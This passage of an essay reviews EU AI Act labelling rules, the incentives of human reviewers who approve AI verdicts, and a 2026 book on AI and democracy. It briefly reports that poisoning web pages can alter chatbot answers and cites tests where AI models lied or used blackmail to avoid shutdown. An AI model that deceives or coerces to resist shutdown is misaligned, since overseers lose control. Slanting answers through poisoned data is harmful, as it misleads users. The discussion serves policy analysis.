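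The EU has made labels compulsory under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission explains that companies providing generative AI must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, sound and video it produces. Those who use such systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written texts that inform the public on matters of public interest. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* adds that national authorities may interpret the duties differently, although companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which the Commission finalised in June 2026. Common technical standards for the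 marks were still in preparation when the December deadline passed, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

In the lecture, Pfeffer called for technologically neutral laws that build the protection of fundamental rights into systems from the start, and cited the principles of the EU's data protection regulation as an example. Article 50 does less than that. It also exempts AI-written texts from labelling if they have gone through human review and somebody holds editorial responsibility for them. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can overrule an AI system's output, can therefore replace the label. Pfeffer thinks this human check isn't enough either.

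### Why the human in the loop goes along

Pfeffer made this argument in an imagined dialogue. One speaker is sure that a person will overrule the AI when the person is right. The other asks who is accountable if the person wrongly overrules a correct suggestion, and the answer is the person. The next question is who is accountable if the person just follows a wrong suggestion, and the answer is "Ehm, no one?!"

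One of his examples of AI in use was detecting benefit fraud. Suppose a clerk must follow or overrule an AI system's verdict on a claim. Let *p* be the clerk's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, *O* the blame for wrongly overruling it and *F* the blame for wrongly following it. The expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *O* for overruling and *p* × *F* for following. A clerk who wants to avoid blame will overrule only if *p* is greater than *O* / (*O* + *F*). If *F* is zero, this threshold is 1, so even a clerk who is 95 per cent sure that the AI is wrong does better to follow it. Skill doesn't change this, because it only makes *p* more accurate.

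But *F* does not have to be zero. If liability rules punish both errors equally, the threshold drops to one half, and the clerk should overrule the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly following the AI brings a quarter as much blame as wrongly overruling it, the threshold is 80 per cent. Pfeffer's conclusion therefore depends on how institutions assign blame, which lawmakers can change.

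Research on doctors suggests that blame is lopsided, though less so than in his dialogue. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 US adults assess a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and then harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, sum up the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. They add that in some legal systems court-appointed experts decide, not jurors. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were likewise less inclined to find a radiologist liable who had agreed with the AI, but they judged the radiologist's liability less harshly when told how often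 the AI makes mistakes. Lawyers could therefore reduce the imbalance without any new law by telling the court the AI's error rates.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different fault in the current rules. They make the person who approves the last step liable, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. The approver therefore has a strong reason to check, but the designer has little reason to make errors rarer or easier to spot. Accident law typically puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which will often be the company rather than the clerk who approved the step.

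Even if blame were perfectly balanced, checking would still take effort. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and the clerk gets 100 points of blame for wrongly following it. A check that finds every error then prevents an average of 2 points of blame per case, and the clerk will skip it if it is more trouble than that. If the AI improves to one error in 200 cases, the check prevents only half a point. The penalty would have to rise as the AI improved, or clerks would stop checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the same problem and proposes a bonus for people who decide independently of the AI. That might work, but it could also pay people to redo work the AI had already done well.

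*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible, and the organisations using the systems to assign competent people to it. Only the providers have to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, although working conditions also contribute to this bias. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to 凤凰网.

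People have reasons besides blame for not correcting a machine. Ostermaier and colleagues also ran a money game in which a player could limit an algorithm's demand on another player, and they concluded that people exploit an algorithm's failures rather than correct them. They call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". The editorial exception in Article 50 does at least require someone to take responsibility for a published text, including any generated falsehoods in it. But if an editor has hundreds of generated texts to approve in a day, each check still takes the same effort.

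## The 2026 book on AI, power and public debate

In his 2024 lecture, Jürgen Pfeffer worried that a handful of companies would control language models. He and two co-authors took up that concern in a book, *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026), which argues that AI under its present control threatens to end democracy. Matthias Pfeffer, who is not related to Jürgen, is a journalist and philosopher. Paul Nemitz is a lawyer who spent thirty years at the European Commission, where he led the work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The title alludes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which the philosopher Karl Popper wrote in exile during the Second World War against people who claimed to know where history was heading.

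The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a centre-left political foundation in Brussels, published the English edition with the Bonn publisher Dietz. The European Parliament helped fund it but does not endorse its views. The authors wrote the book to persuade readers to support a cause, and it is much less cautious than Jürgen Pfeffer's papers on platform data.

### Dictatorship without superintelligence

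The argument starts with the concentration of data and money. A company with billions of users can collect more data than its rivals, train its models on it and buy start-ups that might compete with it. The authors report that ChatGPT had more than 80 per cent of the consumer chatbot market in 2025, and that the big technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the capital for developing generative AI. Governments also depend on these companies. In 2024 the German federal budget set aside about 118 million euros for digital sovereignty and for the country's own data infrastructure and AI, while Microsoft alone received 204.5 million for licences.

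The owners of this technology then ally themselves with politicians who resent the limits democracy puts on them. The authors' main example is Donald Trump's second administration. The companies want fewer laws, the government wants surveillance and influence over opinion, and each can give the other what it wants. An alliance of very rich companies and very powerful states would therefore be enough for an "AI dictatorship", even without superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people in almost every field.

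The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance to get one's way even against resistance. Pfeffer and colleagues think power now lies above all in shaping what people want, so that they don't resist. Pfeffer had called this hypernudging in his lecture.

The evidence for concentration is solid. The alliance is real but may not last, since it rests on recent American events and the convictions of a few billionaires. Nemitz himself has doubts about its future. In the interview *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026), he said a recent OpenAI policy paper mentioned democracy quite often, which he took as a sign that the industry was preparing for the period after Trump. But a company that changes sides keeps its data and its market, and can offer the same bargain to the next autocrat.

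The authors have the least evidence for the power to shape what people want. They show that companies can try to steer people, but not how well this works. They cite the trolley experiment on ChatGPT's advice, which was not about politics. Surveillance is a stronger reason for their fear, because a state that can find its opponents can frighten them without changing their minds. They point to China and to the American immigration agency ICE, which uses Palantir software to search social media.

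### What the book says about synthetic content

The authors are much more alarmed about disinformation than Jürgen Pfeffer was in 2017. They write that generative AI was used in 2024 to produce masses of misinformation aimed at manipulating voters and thus elections. They don't name any election that this misinformation changed, and the Bundestag's reviewers thought a notable effect on public opinion was doubtful.

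Several of their figures don't support their claims. They claim that deceptively authentic artificial posts already make up more than half of the content on the internet, but their source is a 2024 paper by Brian Thompson and colleagues, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. A machine-translated hotel page is synthetic in a way, but nobody made it to deceive, and a human may well have written the original. Jürgen Pfeffer's own TikTok study found the AI tag on 0.5 per cent of videos, which certainly understates the share of AI-generated videos but is far below half.

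The authors also write that a fake, once in circulation, is six times more effective than verified news. They cite a 2018 study, published well before ChatGPT, of how true and false news spreads. It offers little evidence about whether people believe the news. In a passage about OpenAI's Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from a 15-second recording, they mention worldwide losses of 850 billion euros, but that sum includes other kinds of scam.

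Their figures on journalism are more to the point. They cite a University of Maryland study according to which AI wrote 9 per cent of American newspaper articles in 2025 wholly or in part, while 91 per cent of publishers concealed their use of it. Such articles need not be false. But most readers want a label, and a newspaper caught hiding its use of AI may lose the trust that sets it apart from an anonymous website. The authors take this as an argument for compulsory labels. (They put the maximum fine under Article 50 of the AI Act too low, at 10 million euros or 2 per cent of turnover.)

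The authors describe how disinformation could enter chatbots through the texts they learn from. All the major language models train partly on Common Crawl, a collection of pages from more than 70 billion web addresses. According to the authors, researchers have shown that changing a relatively small number of those pages can alter the answers of the next generation of chatbots. The authors assume that public relations firms and secret services are already trying this, but they give no example.

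If planting pages for chatbots works, fakers no longer face their main obstacle, finding an audience. Hardly anyone has to read a planted page as long as the program that collects pages finds it, because the chatbot already has readers. Jürgen Pfeffer's tampering with Twitter's sample was similar in that it also needed hardly any readers.

The owner of a chatbot can influence its answers more directly through fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts how it responds. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. This was so clumsy that it was widely noticed. The authors want companies to disclose how they fine-tune their models, which would help more in cases where users can't see the slant.

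### Feeds, agents and deliberation

Much of the damage the authors describe does not require false content. Platforms train their recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks and viewing time. People keep watching when they are outraged, so the training favours outrage without anyone instructing the algorithm to prefer it. Training a feed to leave people calmer would require thousands of users from every culture and language to report how they felt after seeing something, whereas clicks cost nothing to collect. The authors suspect that such a feed would soon advise people to spend less time online, which a company that sells advertising would not want.

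Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they hold that deliberation requires facts that everyone accepts and people who will look at a question from another person's side and perhaps change their minds. Journalists used to select and check the material for public discussion. On platforms, a hidden algorithm selects it, and people with different feeds may not even be arguing about the same events. The authors expect AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as chat, to divide people further by giving each user the information that fits the user's profile and the operator's interests.

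They are particularly angry about the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. Participants in a discussion write down their opinions, a language model drafts a statement for the whole group, and the participants criticise the draft. The model then revises it to win as much approval as possible. DeepMind reported better results than with human mediators. Habermas objected in a letter to one of the authors. In his theory, people reach agreement by putting themselves in each other's position, and the authors add that a machine cannot do this because it has no perspective of its own.

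The authors are right that people can approve a text without understanding their neighbours any better, but they go much too far when they say that automating public discussion ultimately leads to totalitarianism. In DeepMind's procedure, people still read the draft, criticise it and accept or reject it, as they might with a draft by a human secretary. The objection is strong if the draft replaces the conversation, but fairly weak if people go on to discuss it.

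The book is also somewhat at odds with Jürgen Pfeffer's 2017 claim that facts do not change opinions. If that were generally true, a better supply of facts would do little to improve deliberation. The hopes expressed in the book depend on people being able to change their minds, at least in the right setting.

The authors want universities to help create those surroundings by training "engineers for democracy", modelled on environmental engineers. They would learn about law and society as well as technology, and only people with that qualification would be allowed to judge whether a high-risk AI system is compatible with democracy. The authors also worry about secrecy. Google published the 2017 paper that made today's language models possible, but companies now keep much more of their research to themselves, so universities can no longer be sure that they understand the technology best.

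On teaching, the authors defend subject knowledge, because people can't think critically about something they know nothing about. They cite a study by Michael Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools had weaker critical thinking skills. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. The authors also mention more worrying studies, in which students who used AI got better grades but learned no more.

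### Can AI invent anything?

The authors say that AI will remain unable to invent new things to solve problems "for the foreseeable future". The wording in the German edition, *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026), is "sehr lange" ("a very long time"). They reason that a language model represents an average of what hundreds of millions of people have written, whereas every human brain makes its own connections.

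The English edition came out in April 2026. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI, and it could not have come from averaging existing texts. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove this statement about the distribution of the prime numbers.

The book's claim was wrong about solving problems, though it may be defensible about choosing them. Nemitz told Hendrix in an interview that mathematics doesn't explain which question a professor of mathematics will choose to ask next, and a human posed this one.

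They give part of the reason themselves in their chapter on how AI works, where they explain that DeepMind's systems for chess and Go learned by playing against themselves, with wins and losses as feedback, and not from human games. They add that developers increasingly train language models with feedback too. A system that learns from the results of its own attempts isn't limited to the average of what people have already done.

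The mathematical limits in the book don't support the claim either. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing proved a few years later that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. If a program *H* could do this, a programmer could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D* itself. *D* would then run forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stop if *H* predicts that it will run forever, so *H* would be wrong about *D* in both cases.

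Both proofs rule out a method that settles every question of a certain kind. They don't stop a machine from settling a particular question, however hard, and they don't show that people can escape the same limits. The authors also infer that a machine more intelligent than humans would be more fallible than humans, which doesn't follow. Turing's result means a machine can't always be right, but it could still be wrong less often than people.

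The argument about power still holds, because a company can watch its users, steer them and make them dependent without an AI that invents anything. Inventive AI would strengthen the argument. Dictators have always needed officials, soldiers and experts, some of whom may refuse to obey, and the more work AI can do, the fewer people a dictator has to win over. The authors describe OpenAI's five levels of AI autonomy, which end with entire organisations that run without people.

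The proof counts more heavily against what the authors say about superintelligence. They don't rule it out, and they take the problem of controlling it seriously, citing tests in which AI models lied or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. But they treat most warnings about an AI that wipes out humanity as a distraction from the power that companies already have, and they expected progress in language models to level off. That was a reasonable prediction for sceptics to make in 2025, but by the end of 2026 it looks like a poor one. People who worry about the companies' power have reason to worry about losing control of the technology too.

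Nemitz told Hendrix that people have both the legitimacy and the abilities to decide for themselves. If machines become better at solving problems, the case for democracy based on ability weakens, but the case based on legitimacy still holds because people who have to live under a law have a claim to a say in it, even if a machine could draft a better one.

### The plan for Europe

FEPS sums up the remedies in *The open future and its enemies* (Nemitz, Pfeffer and Pfeffer, 2026) as smart regulation, consistent enforcement of European law, decentralisation and digital sovereignty.

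The authors use "smart regulation" to mean strict limits for dominant companies and more freedom for small and medium-sized ones. They object that manufacturers certify their own products under the AI Act, and they see a need for independent tests before an AI system goes on sale. They also want to ban comprehensive personality profiles, which in their view already violate the GDPR. This ban would probably do more against personalised disinformation than their other proposals, because a sender who knows nothing about a reader can't tailor a lie to that reader, however easy it has become to write one.

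They take a blunter approach to bots, arguing that freedom of expression belongs to humans, so the law should shut down AI systems that flood public debate with fake news, illegal statements and lies. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a lie, and a person who runs a bot could claim its posts as their own speech.

The authors think weak enforcement does as much harm as missing laws. Separate authorities deal with competition, data protection and AI, and a large company can tie up each one's staff in court for years. They want to merge these authorities into a single independent body like the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which once fined Facebook several billion dollars. Meanwhile, a short EU law could allow the existing authorities to share what they find. They also want citizens and civil society groups to be able to sue, so that enforcement doesn't depend on officials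 alone. A single authority would be stronger but also easier for a hostile government to capture, and the authors note that the Trump administration set out to restrict the FTC's independence.

To show why Europe needs digital sovereignty, Pfeffer and his two co-authors describe the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. After the United States sanctioned him, he lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal and could no longer pay with Visa or Mastercard. They put Europe's dependence on American digital technology at 80 per cent. They want public bodies to buy open-source software, which anyone may inspect and adapt, and to insist on being able to move their data to another provider. Schleswig-Holstein is already moving its 60,000 civil servants away from Microsoft, and one of the three authors helped to develop a score that Munich can use to identify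 its critical dependencies. Part of the last chapter covers technology that avoids concentrations of power "by design".

The most ambitious plan is a European news platform. It would carry reports from professional media in all 27 member states and translate them automatically, so that a reader in Portugal could follow a debate in Finland. Users would make their own selection, so the platform would need no newsroom. It would have permanent public funding, and an independent institution would run the technology. The authors compare this to a road system that the state builds and the media use. They also propose social networks under European rules, and point to Eurosky, an initiative building on the open protocol behind Bluesky.

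Translation is a sensible use of AI here, and the authors accept that it will make mistakes. But they say the platform would multiply the news available in each country by 27, and people's reading time won't grow to match. The platform would also compete for attention with feeds designed to hold people as long as possible, and the authors explain very well why those feeds are hard to beat. It could still be valuable to journalists, who might find foreign reports there and bring them to a larger public.

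### Regulation and its critics

Critics of European regulation say it stifles innovation. The authors reply that American companies came to dominate Europe because it enforced its laws too weakly, not because it had too many. They also point out that American companies face lawsuits for billions, in which judges apply old laws after the damage has happened, while Europe tries to set rules beforehand through elected parliaments. This is a fair reply to the claim that the United States has no constraints, but it doesn't show that European rules help innovation. The prediction that the world will want AI that safeguards democracy is so far only a hope.

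The three authors think voluntary principles are no substitute for law, because ethics can educate people and guide individuals, but only a law can force a company to comply. They count more than 80 codes of AI ethics and see no evidence that these have changed the behaviour of the large AI companies. Even so, all three belong to a group of 16 experts who agreed on ten rules for the digital world, and the Technical University of Munich lists *The Power of 10: New Rules for the Digital World* (2026) among Jürgen Pfeffer's publications.

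Hendrix asked whether this was a "doomer book". Nemitz said it was the opposite, because it tells readers that they can still shape the future. He complained that the Commission's recent proposals to loosen digital rules catered to a feeling of overregulation and had little empirical basis. Yet he and his co-authors reject the demand that lawmakers wait for empirical evidence of harm before regulating AI, so they expect more proof for weakening a law than for passing one.

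They justify this with the precautionary principle, which says that the possibility of very serious damage is reason enough to act. The principle works well for preventing a dictatorship, which is much harder to undo than a delay in selling a product, but less well for preventing smaller harms, because bad rules can be hard to undo too. The authors say that the best laws stay in force for decades or even centuries, which is a good reason to want some evidence before passing one.
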